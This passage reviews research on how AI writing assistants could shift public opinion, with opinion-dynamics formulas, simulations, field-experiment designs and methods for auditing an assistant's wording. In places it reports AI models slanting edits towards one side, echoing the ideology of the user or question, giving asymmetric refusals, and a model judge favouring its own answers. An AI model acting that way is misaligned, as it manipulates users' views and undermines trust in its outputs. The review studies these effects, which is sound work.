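In the model, an opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Everyone starts with an original opinion, and the same steps then repeat:

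1. Each person writes a post that expresses her current opinion.
2. The AI edits the post, which may move the opinion it expresses.
3. Her neighbours in the network see only the edited version.
4. Each person forms a new opinion by mixing her own original opinion with the edited opinions of her neighbours.

As a formula, person *i*'s next opinion is

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

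Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original opinion. *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of attention that person *i* gives to neighbour *j*, and *f* is the AI's edit. Without *f*, this is a standard model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 and later researchers have tested on real groups.

In the simplest version, the edit is

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

where *m* is the share of the original opinion that the AI keeps, and ν is its neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. It pulls every other opinion towards ν.

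Suppose a city is debating a rent cap and the average opinion is 0.45, slightly against. People have a stubbornness of 0.3, and the AI rewrites each post by giving a weight of 0.8 to the person's opinion and 0.2 to a target of 0.7. This moves the average post from 0.45 to 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50, a one-off bias of 0.05.

After reading the edited posts, people's average opinion is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.485. They then write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI also edits. The average rises to 0.505 in the next round and 0.516 in the one after, and settles at about 0.53. It stops there because people keep giving some weight to their original opinions, and because the AI changes posts less as they get closer to 0.7.

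The long-run shift is the one-off bias times a multiplier:

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)} = \frac{0.7}{0.3+0.7\times 0.2} \approx 1.59$$

That gives 0.05 × 1.59, or about 0.08. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Under those conditions, the average would have stayed at 0.45 without the AI.

The result depends heavily on stubbornness. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

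| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

If people give at least half the weight to their original opinion, the multiplier is always below 1, so the network weakens the AI's bias.

### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on maps of real social networks. The largest set of results uses part of Twitter, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. The links were real, but the researchers made up the users' opinions and stubbornness. To simulate the AI's edits, they used the shifts they had measured when Gemma 3 12B edited human texts on each topic.

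In the main scenario, 40% of users started out in favour and 60% against, average stubbornness was 0.3, and 60% of users had the AI edit everything they posted. On abortion, the average opinion stayed against it if nobody used the AI and became more favourable as more people used it. Across topics, the more the AI's edits leaned in one direction, the further the average opinion ended up in that direction. Simulations on parts of Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

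The researchers then varied stubbornness and the initial split of opinion on abortion. The long-run shift was at most 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the simple version of the model, this ratio can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is stubbornness, so the limit is about 2.3 when stubbornness is 0.3. To reach 8.9, stubbornness would have to be about 0.1 or lower, so that people gave their neighbours roughly nine times as much weight as their own original opinion. This limit doesn't strictly apply to the simulations, which used more complicated edits and unequal influence, but their shift also grew as people became less stubborn.

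A large multiplier can still produce a small shift. If the one-off bias were 0.01, multiplying it by 8.9 would move the average by about 0.09. A step in the model has no fixed duration, so the simulations can't show whether a shift would take weeks or decades.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) announced their study under the headline *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. That claim is stronger than the study supports, because no human participant read an edited post.

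### How much depends on the assumptions

In the simulation, users who adopt the AI use it for every post. Real people use these tools for only some posts, and LinkedIn withdrew its rewriting button. If the AI edited only a random tenth of the posts about the rent cap, the long-run shift would fall from 0.08 to about 0.01.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also let AI use and stubbornness change over time. The shift became larger when people with strong opinions were quicker to stop using the AI, and smaller when disagreement made people less stubborn. Both results are the opposite of what one might expect, so it is hard to guess how more realistic behaviour would change the outcome.

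Each simulation also uses a single AI with a single pattern of bias. The language models the researchers tested mostly leaned the same way, which makes this assumption more reasonable. But on abortion, the models' edits favoured one side, while the context that Grok added on X favoured the other. In the rent example, if half the posts went through an AI that pulled towards 0.7 and half through one that pulled equally hard towards 0.2, the average would not move.

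Some tools may pull text towards the middle, as the browsers' news summaries mostly did. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly found more neutral essays among heavy AI users. With a neutral point of 0.5, the shift in the rent example would be under 0.02. Röttger and colleagues instead found that AI made writers seem more extreme. The simple version of the model can't represent this, because its AI always draws opinions together. If *m* were slightly above 1, the AI would push posts away from the neutral point, which at 0.5 would give a small advantage to whichever side was already ahead.

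Readers in the model take every post at face value. Real readers might trust a post less if they suspect AI wrote it, but they are bad at telling whether it did. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people with expertise in machine learning couldn't reliably identify research abstracts that AI had written or edited, though they were confident in their guesses. They rated AI-edited abstracts as the most trustworthy, but judged abstracts differently depending on whether they thought AI was involved. If readers' suspicions are no better than chance, they will discount human posts as often as AI ones, and the AI's share of the influence will stay the same.

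Labels could make the suspicion more accurate, but they may not make readers much more cautious. When Khatiwada and colleagues told people that an AI had altered the news article, average trust fell by only about a quarter of a point out of 7. (The paper's abstract reports a modest improvement in trust, but the results show a drop.) These readers also saw the original article before rating it again, so the label may not have caused even that small drop.

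Finally, the model leaves out news coverage and personal experiences such as losing a job or getting a rent increase. Suppose half of the neighbours' influence in the rent example went instead to news coverage that no AI had edited, and that this coverage stayed at the original average of 0.45. The long-run shift would then be about 0.02 instead of 0.08. This fits the finding that competing frames weaken framing effects. But the news would reduce the shift less if journalists wrote it with the same AI tools, or if people read it in summaries that shared the AI's bias.

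## Measuring attitude change among users of a deployed assistant

No published field experiment seems to have randomly given people an everyday writing assistant and measured their political attitudes some weeks later. Researchers have run similar experiments on social media feeds, so the design for such a study is fairly clear.

Suppose a company plans to add a "polish" button to its email and document editor. Six weeks before the launch, a polling firm asks users who have agreed to take part for their views on a dozen topics, including a rent cap. The company then gives the button to a random half of these users and withholds it from the rest for three months. Near the end of that period, the polling firm surveys both groups again on several topics, including the rent cap. Companies often release features in stages anyway, so choosing at random who waits would be a small change for them.

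Alternatively, everyone could get the rewrite button, in one of two versions. One keeps the writer's nouns, and the other may replace "landlord" with "property owner". Both versions save people the same amount of time, so a difference in attitudes would have to come from the wording. That difference would probably be smaller than the one between people with the button and people without it.

People without the button may still paste their drafts into a chat assistant, and they will read emails their colleagues have polished. Both would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. The company could reduce the second problem by randomising whole workplaces, but people in the same workplace tend to have similar views, so each extra person adds less information. With 50 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.02 between colleagues' views, the experiment would need about twice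 as many people as one that randomised individuals (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98).

### Comparing users with non-users

If the company skipped the experiment and only surveyed people who use the button and people who don't, it would probably be comparing groups whose attitudes already differed. Adjusting for income and home ownership would probably remove only part of that difference.

Surveying the same people twice doesn't fully rule out other causes of attitude change. A new job managing rented flats, for example, could lead someone to start polishing her emails with the assistant and to become more sympathetic to landlords in the same month.

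Researchers can make the same mistake in a randomised experiment if they split the people who got the button into heavy and light users, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their essay writers, because people choose how often to press it. The safe comparison is between everyone who got the button, including people who never pressed it, and everyone who didn't get it.

### How many people the experiment needs

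Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin that puts 80% of experiments past that point. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

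A baseline survey reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can adjust for differences that existed beforehand. If people's answers in the baseline and final surveys have a correlation of 0.7, the number falls by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Dropout increases the number who must enrol, and the last column below assumes that only 22% of them answer the final survey.

| True effect (*d*) | Final answers per group | With a baseline survey | People to enrol per group, with a baseline |
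|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 200 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 | 14,500 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 20,000 | 91,000 |

An academic team can afford the study in the first row and, with a good grant, the one in the second. At $10 per participant, 780 people cost $7,800 and 78,000 people cost $780,000. A team that found no effect with 2,500 people per group and no baseline could rule out an effect of 0.2 with some confidence, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.05.

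A large company has enough users for the sample in the third row, but those users would still have to answer surveys. If one in 50 answered, the company would have to invite about 3.9 million people.

On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.02 means that about one person in 100 gives a different answer. In a state with seven million voters, that would be 70,000 people if everyone used the tool. Mor Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election, although people can change their opinion about rents without changing their vote.

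A small average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. If only one user in ten writes anything about housing during the experiment, and the button moves those people by 0.2, the average effect is 0.02. Researchers could need fewer than 78,000 people if they recruited only those who regularly write about housing. They would have to choose these people before assigning the button, because the button might affect who writes about housing.

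### Two experiments on social media feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They didn't need X's cooperation because users could choose between the feeds themselves. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the last. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, and the researchers analyzed everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they had kept to it.

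Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policies and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The group that started with the algorithm was about three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off.

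Academics could copy this design by paying a random half of a group of Gmail users to turn off Help Me Write. But if those people had already used the tool for two years, they might have picked up its vocabulary or arguments, and turning it off for seven weeks wouldn't undo that. The experiment could then find no effect even though the tool had changed their views. It would be better to recruit people who have never used the tool and pay half of them to start.

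Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Their five alternative rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. By the formula above, a simple comparison would need about 17,000 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably, and they had 9,386 in total. Their baseline survey made the estimate more precise, but experiments that are small relative to the effect being studied tend to overestimate it when they detect it.

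The dropout figure in the table comes from this experiment. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers also excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week. They found no difference between the rankings in how many people left. Such a difference would have made these losses a serious problem.

Academics could use a browser extension to test rewriting too. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes one that places survey questions inside live platforms, and its developers plan to add AI models that can rewrite posts on the user's own computer. But Stray and colleagues' extension couldn't change what people saw in phone apps, and when Gauthier and colleagues offered 6,043 people extra money to run an extension that recorded their feeds, only 784 did so at the start.

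### Being offered the tool and accepting its text

Suppose the experiment finds that people who got the button moved 0.05 standard deviations towards the landlords' side. This is the effect of being offered the tool, averaged over people who used it constantly and people who ignored it. The company needs this estimate when deciding whether to release the button.

A user may care more about what happens if she accepts the AI's text. Say that 30% of people with the button accepted AI wording about housing, and so did 5% of the others, who got it from a chat assistant. The usual estimate divides the effect of the offer by the difference in acceptance:

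$$\frac{0.05}{0.30 - 0.05} = 0.2$$

The button changed the behaviour of only 25 people in 100, so the estimate attributes the whole shift to them. If those 25 move by 0.2 and the rest don't move, the average shift is 0.05. The estimate applies only to people who accept AI wording because they have the button. It assumes that the button puts nobody off accepting such wording, and that it affects attitudes only through the text people accept.

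That last assumption fails if seeing the AI's wording is enough to move people, as some of the autocomplete results suggest. Suppose everyone with the tool sees its suggestions and moves a little, and people who accept them move further. All of these cases produce the same data:

| Effect of seeing suggestions | Extra effect of accepting them | Effect of the offer | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
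| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

In the last row, accepting the text has no effect, but the usual estimate is still 0.2. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

The problem is easier to handle with a polish button than with autocomplete, because users see a rewrite only when they ask for one. Researchers can count everyone who asked, whether or not they accepted the result. If the button raised the share of users who asked for a rewrite by 40 percentage points, the estimated combined effect of seeing a rewrite and perhaps accepting it would be 0.05 / 0.40, or about 0.13. This estimate could still be wrong if the button affects attitudes in another way, such as by making writing so easy that people get into more arguments about rents.

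Researchers could also pay people to use the tool. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American election, some participants got only recommendations of political video creators to follow. Others also got a dollar for each one they followed, or could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. A comparison group got similar encouragement to follow creators who avoided politics. In a study of AI rewriting, the comparison group could use the tool to polish restaurant reviews, which would help separate the effect of rewording opinions from the effect of using AI more.

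### Survey questions that mislead

If the tool replaces "landlord" with "property owner", the survey shouldn't ask whether landlords have too much power. People who have spent three months reading "property owner" might start to reserve "landlord" for the bad ones, and then give a harsher answer without thinking any worse of the person they pay rent to. Asking whether the city should limit yearly rent increases avoids both words. Researchers could also ask a random half of each group the question with "landlord" and the other half with "property owner". If the tool appeared to change answers to only one version, it probably changed what the word means to people more than what they think about rents.

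People may also remember their answer to the baseline survey and repeat it. If a third of them do, a real shift of 0.06 shows up as 0.04, and detecting it takes more than twice as many people. Jakesch and colleagues avoided this by not asking beforehand, but then had to rely on people's recollections, which the assistant had apparently shifted too.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, then asked again after a spoken conversation with GPT-4o. To make the first answer less memorable, they used a single question and put it among others about social media and climate change. Opinions moved in a feminist direction even when the researchers hadn't given the model a position to defend. The control group recorded their own views aloud, so the researchers could separate the model's influence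 from the effect of thinking about the subject. The study tested conversation rather than rewording, but it suggests that an assistant can shift opinions without a deliberate slant.

In a field experiment, the weeks between surveys would make the first answer harder to remember. As a check, researchers could leave the rent cap question out of the baseline survey for a random half of the participants. If the button seemed to have a larger effect on those people, the others were probably staying closer to their first answers to be consistent. However, detecting that difference would take far more participants than detecting the effect itself.

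If a company has software score its users' posts instead of surveying them, the scores of people with the polish button could change even if their attitudes didn't, because their posts contain the AI's words. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, warn that software which estimates people's psychological traits from their writing can be a poor substitute for a questionnaire, and they weren't considering text that an AI had partly written. Answers typed into a survey's text box can have the same problem if the polish button works there, so multiple-choice questions are safer.

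### Whether the effect lasts or builds up

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to change people's minds about British policies in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance.

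These models produced open arguments, so their effects may fade at a different rate from the effects of a reworded sentence. If the 0.2 shift from slanted autocomplete faded as much, about 0.03 would remain, and detecting it would again take about 17,000 people per group.

People use writing assistants again and again, though. Suppose each week's use moves a person's attitude by *s*, and a share *k* of the accumulated shift survives to the next week. The total approaches

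$$\frac{s}{1-k}$$

If each week of use adds a shift *s* of 0.02 and half of the accumulated shift survives each week, the total levels off at 0.04. If 90% survives, it levels off at 0.2. A laboratory study of a single session would find 0.02 in both cases. The formula assumes that the tool influences people as much in the tenth week as in the first, which is doubtful if it keeps making the same points.

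The company could find out which case applies by removing the button for a random half of its users after three months and surveying everyone a month later. Among users who lost the button, about 6% of the shift would remain if half of it persists from each week to the next, and about two-thirds would remain if 90% persists.

Repeated use may also change how people treat the assistant. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and felt closer to it with each session, and they told it more about themselves. If people check an assistant's text less carefully once they trust it, a single-session study would underestimate its influence.

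Some recent long-term experiments on chatbots are large enough to be useful models, but they didn't measure political attitudes. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to use one of three chatbots or none. Those with a chatbot consulted it about personal problems 12 times in three weeks. Studies of moral views have measured people at useful intervals, but their samples were small. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a study that measured views a week before the conversation and again two weeks after it, but had only 124 participants. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that were still present after about two weeks in a study of 47 people. The researchers designed that study to detect a large effect, so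 it provides little evidence about the small effects an ordinary rewriting tool might have.

### Consent and access to the data

Companies constantly test versions of their products on users who have agreed only to the general terms of service. That is hard to defend when the test might change people's political views. In 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people for a week to see whether their moods would change. When the results came out in 2014, many people objected that Facebook hadn't asked those users for consent.

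But asking people for consent can change the result. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had chatbots argue with 3,208 Americans about politics. A short warning that AI models can present information selectively cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling them which way the chatbot would argue made no clear further difference. So even a vague consent form might make an assistant look less influential than it normally is. Warnings didn't protect people against slanted autocomplete, so the problem may be smaller for writing tools. A reasonable compromise is to tell people that the study compares versions of a writing tool and asks about current issues, let them leave at any time, and explain the full purpose at the end.

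Consent at the start may not be enough for a study that lasts months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants change what they have agreed to during the study. For example, a participant might be happy to share how often she presses the rewording button, but want to stop sharing when she has to write to her landlord about an eviction.

The study would also create a list of participants' political opinions, which neither their employers nor the company should see. The polling firm could keep the survey answers. For each person, the company could send the researchers only a code number, her group and how often she used the button, so nobody would need to read her drafts.

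Adding random noise to the answers before they leave a person's device would further protect users' privacy. For example, the survey software could replace a random half of all yes-or-no answers with a coin toss, so that nobody could be certain how any one person had answered. This would halve the measured difference between the groups, so the experiment would need about four times as many people.

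Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies own most of the records of how people use AI over long periods, so outsiders often depend on their cooperation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), for example, reports a month-long randomised experiment that researchers ran with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI every day. In a study of political attitudes, the researchers should publish their plan in advance and have the right to publish whatever they find, because the company would prefer a finding that its rewording feature doesn't change users' opinions.

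## Auditing an assistant's wording

An audit systematically tests a tool's outputs against a stated standard. It needs only the tool and a supply of texts, whereas a field experiment on attitudes takes months and thousands of people. Either the developer or outsiders can run an audit. The results can show which tools and topics are worth studying in a field experiment, though they can't show that anyone's views have changed.

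### A push to one side and a pull to the middle

Suppose auditors want to test a polish button on posts about a rent cap. They would:

1. Collect several hundred posts that people wrote without AI, half for the cap and half against it.
2. Run each post through the tool several times, with the product's real instructions and the requests users actually make, such as "fix the grammar" or "make this more engaging".
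3. Score every version from 0 (against the cap) to 1 (in favour), without telling the scorers which version is the original.
4. Average the change separately for each side.

Tsirtsis and colleagues made three requests per post and collected five outputs for each request, giving 15 edits of every post. Edits of the same post tend to shift in similar ways, so 15 of them provide less information than single edits of 15 different posts. The researchers accounted for this in their statistical model, and auditors who ignore it will be too confident in their results.

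If posts for the cap rise by 0.03 and posts against it rise by 0.09, then

$$\text{push} = \frac{0.03 + 0.09}{2} = 0.06 \qquad \text{pull} = \frac{0.09 - 0.03}{2} = 0.03$$

The push is the directional bias, which moves both sides' posts 0.06 towards the cap. The pull moves each side's posts 0.03 towards the middle, so overall the supporters' posts rise by 0.03 and the opponents' posts rise by 0.09.

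A negative pull means the tool drives the two sides apart. If posts for the cap rise by 0.05 and posts against it fall by 0.05, the push is zero and the pull is −0.05. An audit should therefore report both numbers.

Some of the pull may come from the scoring. A post that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise, and a post that scored too high the first time because of an odd phrase will probably score lower after almost any edit. Auditors can estimate this effect by having people paraphrase some of the posts without changing their meaning, then scoring the paraphrases. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, used a control of this kind when they audited models that predict what Reddit users think of AI systems. Paraphrasing another user's message changed the predicted opinion by an average of −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas adding arguments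 to the message changed it by 0.45.

An audit needs far fewer texts than a field experiment needs people. If the change varies between posts with a standard deviation of 0.15, 200 posts per side are enough to measure the push to within about 0.015.

### Counting the terms a tool replaces

Changing "landlord" to "property owner" may barely affect a stance score, so auditors should count such substitutions directly. Suppose they take 200 posts containing "landlord" and 200 containing "property owner". The tool changes "landlord" to "property owner" in 60 of the first set, and "property owner" to "landlord" in 10 of the second:

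$$\frac{60}{200} - \frac{10}{200} = 30\% - 5\% = 25 \text{ percentage points}$$

The margin of error is about 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain this asymmetry. If the tool made each change 30% of the time, the asymmetry would be zero. Users might still find the tool annoying, but it wouldn't favour either term.

The two sets of posts may differ in other ways. People who write "property owner" may write more formally, and a tool that mostly edits informal text would then seem to favor their term. Auditors can avoid this problem by testing every post with both terms. But some posts will then sound odd ("my property owner won't fix the boiler"), which is a good reason to change the word. Running the test with both the original and the swapped posts is probably worthwhile.

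The tool's effect on everyday vocabulary also depends on how common each term is, so the asymmetry alone doesn't show how large that effect would be. If 900 of 1,000 posts say "landlord" and 100 say "property owner", the same rates would change 270 posts from "landlord" to "property owner" and 5 the other way. The share of posts that say "property owner" would rise from 10% to 36.5%.

Sometimes the assistant drops the term entirely. "Rising rents are putting real pressure on households" contains neither "landlord" nor "property owner", so auditors who counted only swaps would miss the omission. For chat replies, they could ask the same question with each term and count how often the reply uses the other term.

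### Who chooses the terms, and what counts as neutral

An audit needs a list of paired terms to test. For *Framing the Narrative*, a study of how political wording affects AI answers, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose pairs such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", then reviewed the list themselves. This is quick, but a model that uses "property owner" as its ordinary word for a landlord may not identify it as one side's term, so the list could omit the substitutions the model makes most often.

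Auditors could instead start by listing every term the tool often replaces, then ask people on both sides of the issue which replacements favour one side. If they tested 1,000 replacements at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would look lopsided by chance, so they would need to check the suspicious ones on new posts.

A fairly simple standard for a tool that edits a person's own text is to keep the writer's term unless it is wrong or the writer has asked for a different tone. Nobody then has to decide whether a word like "landlord" is neutral. The standard is less useful if the writer asks for something "more professional", and it doesn't settle which term a chat assistant should use in its own replies.

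One way to audit chat replies is to ask users which ones they consider neutral. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors that measured slant by how users perceived the answers. Users overwhelmingly thought some of the most popular models leaned left, and a small change to the prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. This method makes neutrality measurable, but users can misjudge it. Most people who wrote with deliberately slanted autocomplete called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

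### Tracing a bias to one instruction

An audit is more useful if it also identifies what causes a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this for X's "Explain this post" feature by removing the feature's guidelines one at a time. They ran it five times on each of the 78 posts about abortion. Grok returned three single-sentence claims each time, or 1,170 in all. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

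When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap was 24 percentage points in support (95% credible interval 9 to 38) and 4 points in opposition (1 to 8).

These gaps alone don't prove that the instructions favour the pro-life side, because the posts also differed. The pro-life posts may have made points that were easier to support with facts. Removing instructions is a better test because the posts stay the same. Without the guideline about challenging mainstream narratives, the gap in support shrank by 20 points (11 to 28), and neither gap was distinguishable from zero. None of the other three guidelines significantly increased both gaps. The guideline asking for scientific studies reduced the number of neutral claims, and the one asking for relevant context increased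 it.

The test can't identify which part of Grok's guideline matters, because the same sentence also includes the instruction to "remain objective". It also doesn't show what the guideline would do without the other three. The posts were from 2016 and covered a single topic, so the results may not apply to current posts on other topics, such as immigration.

Outsiders could run this test because X had published the feature's instructions. If a company keeps the instructions for its polish button secret, outsiders can still measure the button's bias, but only the company can remove instructions to find its cause.

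### Fifty pairs of opposing subjects

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat similar left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. Its benchmark has 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers asked models to describe each subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, and worded each request five ways, which made 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 judged the answers.

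The first score, sentiment consistency, is higher when the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric. The judge looks for 38 techniques in seven categories: selection of information, framing, word choice, agency and causality, sourcing, deflection, and double standards. Many of these could also appear in an edit, including partisan labels ("death tax" for "inheritance tax"), euphemisms, sentences that leave out who did something, and verbs that cast doubt on one side's statements ("claimed") but not the other's ("noted"). In one example, GPT-5.5 blamed Christianity itself for various harms. When asked for the same criticism of Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and blamed extremist movements and particular interpretations.

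A model could score well on sentiment consistency by hedging about everything, so the second score, helpfulness consistency, measures how fully the model does what the user asked.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
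| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The sentiment score measures only how much the answers differ, so it can't show which side a model favours. Some of the pairs are also debatable. The benchmark pairs empathy, as the left-wing item, with logic, and the supermarket Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Fair answers about the two items in such a pair might differ.

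Phan and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 with the standing instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its chat app. With these instructions, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. This is a good reason to audit a product with its real instructions.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a training method based on the same taxonomy. For each of about 500 political topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one subtly left-wing answer and one subtly right-wing answer. During training, Qwen3-14B answered questions on these topics, and a judge placed each answer on a scale between the two. An answer in the middle earned 4 points, one slightly to either side earned 2, and one at either end earned 1. The researchers multiplied this score by 3 if the answer was helpful, by 1 if it was evasive, and by 0 if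 it was unusable. A balanced, helpful answer therefore earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a helpful but strongly slanted one 3. On about 500 other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

We should expect some improvement, because the training rewarded what the benchmark measures. But the model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which uses quite different requests. The method's definition of balance is a harder problem, because it uses the midpoint between two AI-written answers. If the left-wing answer is strongly slanted and the right-wing one only mildly, the midpoint will lean left, and so will the trained model.

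All the requests in the benchmark ask for new text, so the results are weak evidence about how these models edit other people's drafts, especially as a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it edits. The training method might be easier to apply to editing, though, because the user's draft could define the target. The judge would reward an edit for keeping the draft's stance, and nobody would need to write a left-wing and a right-wing version.

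### Answers that follow the user's terms

People on different sides of an issue use different words for it, and models' answers change with the wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote two versions of each question, each using terms that people on one side tend to use. On a five-point scale, the models' answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points, in the direction of the terms in the question. The researchers call this ideological mimicry.

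Changing the terms made the seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs on average, and the three closed models in 4.2%. Individual models differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The effect of changing the terms was largest for the war in Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and smallest for immigration (0.28).

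Part of this may be reasonable. The paired terms weren't always exact synonyms, so some models may have answered a slightly different question, as Americans probably did when the survey said "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor". That doesn't explain why models answered the same question differently depending on how the researchers described the user. They gave more liberal answers to users described as liberal and more conservative answers to those described as conservative, with gaps of 0.61 to 1.48 points.

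A model can look neutral when auditors ask neutral questions and still give landlords and tenants quite different answers. What the model infers about the person asking can also affect the results. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on three standard political tests, but the answers shifted considerably when the prompt identified the person asking as a conservative Republican. Auditors should vary both the vocabulary of their questions and what they tell the model about the user.

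If models do something similar when they edit, the audit would find a negative pull, because posts written in one side's vocabulary would move further towards that side. This is a prediction, since Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested only answers to questions. A negative pull would fit the finding that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme.

### How far to trust the scores

A scorer's mistakes can look like bias. Suppose a tool changes only the style of a thousand posts, half for a rent cap and half against, and the scorer labels each version as for or against. It labels all the originals correctly, but mislabels 15% of the polished posts against the cap as in favour, and 5% of those in favour as against. The audit would report a push of 0.05 and a pull of 0.10, though no opinion has changed. If both errors were equally common, they would cancel out in the push but not in the pull.

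Tsirtsis and colleagues partly checked for this. Software trained on single sentences correctly classified 84.4% of tweets about abortion, compared with 87.6% for software trained on tweets. This suggests that a change of format alone doesn't greatly reduce accuracy. But people wrote both kinds of text, and AI-polished posts might cause different errors.

The problem remains when a language model is the judge. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that rewording a text without changing its meaning can change a model's judgement of the text's political stance. Larger models were less likely to switch sides but more likely to become neutral or uncertain, which an auditor could mistake for a sign that the rewording had made the text more moderate.

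Judges may also favour their own answers. Phan and colleagues repeated their evaluation with three other judges, and the model they had trained came first every time. But among six leading models, GPT-5.5 had the best average score when it was the judge and came fourth with each of the other judges. Its lead when judging itself was tiny, so this only hints at favouritism, but it is a good reason not to let a company's model grade that company's product.

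Results also vary with the request. Grok 4.1 Fast's sentiment consistency was 71% when the request began "Argue that" and 18% when it began "Tell me how". An overall score can therefore depend heavily on which requests the auditors include.

Average shifts seem more reliable than counts of texts that changed sides. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored the open-weight models' free-text answers with three different judges, the share that switched sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge, but all three judges' scores showed a shift towards the user's terms. In a sample of 200 answers, human scorers were within one point of the combined AI score for 95%, but put only 80.5% on the same side as that score did.

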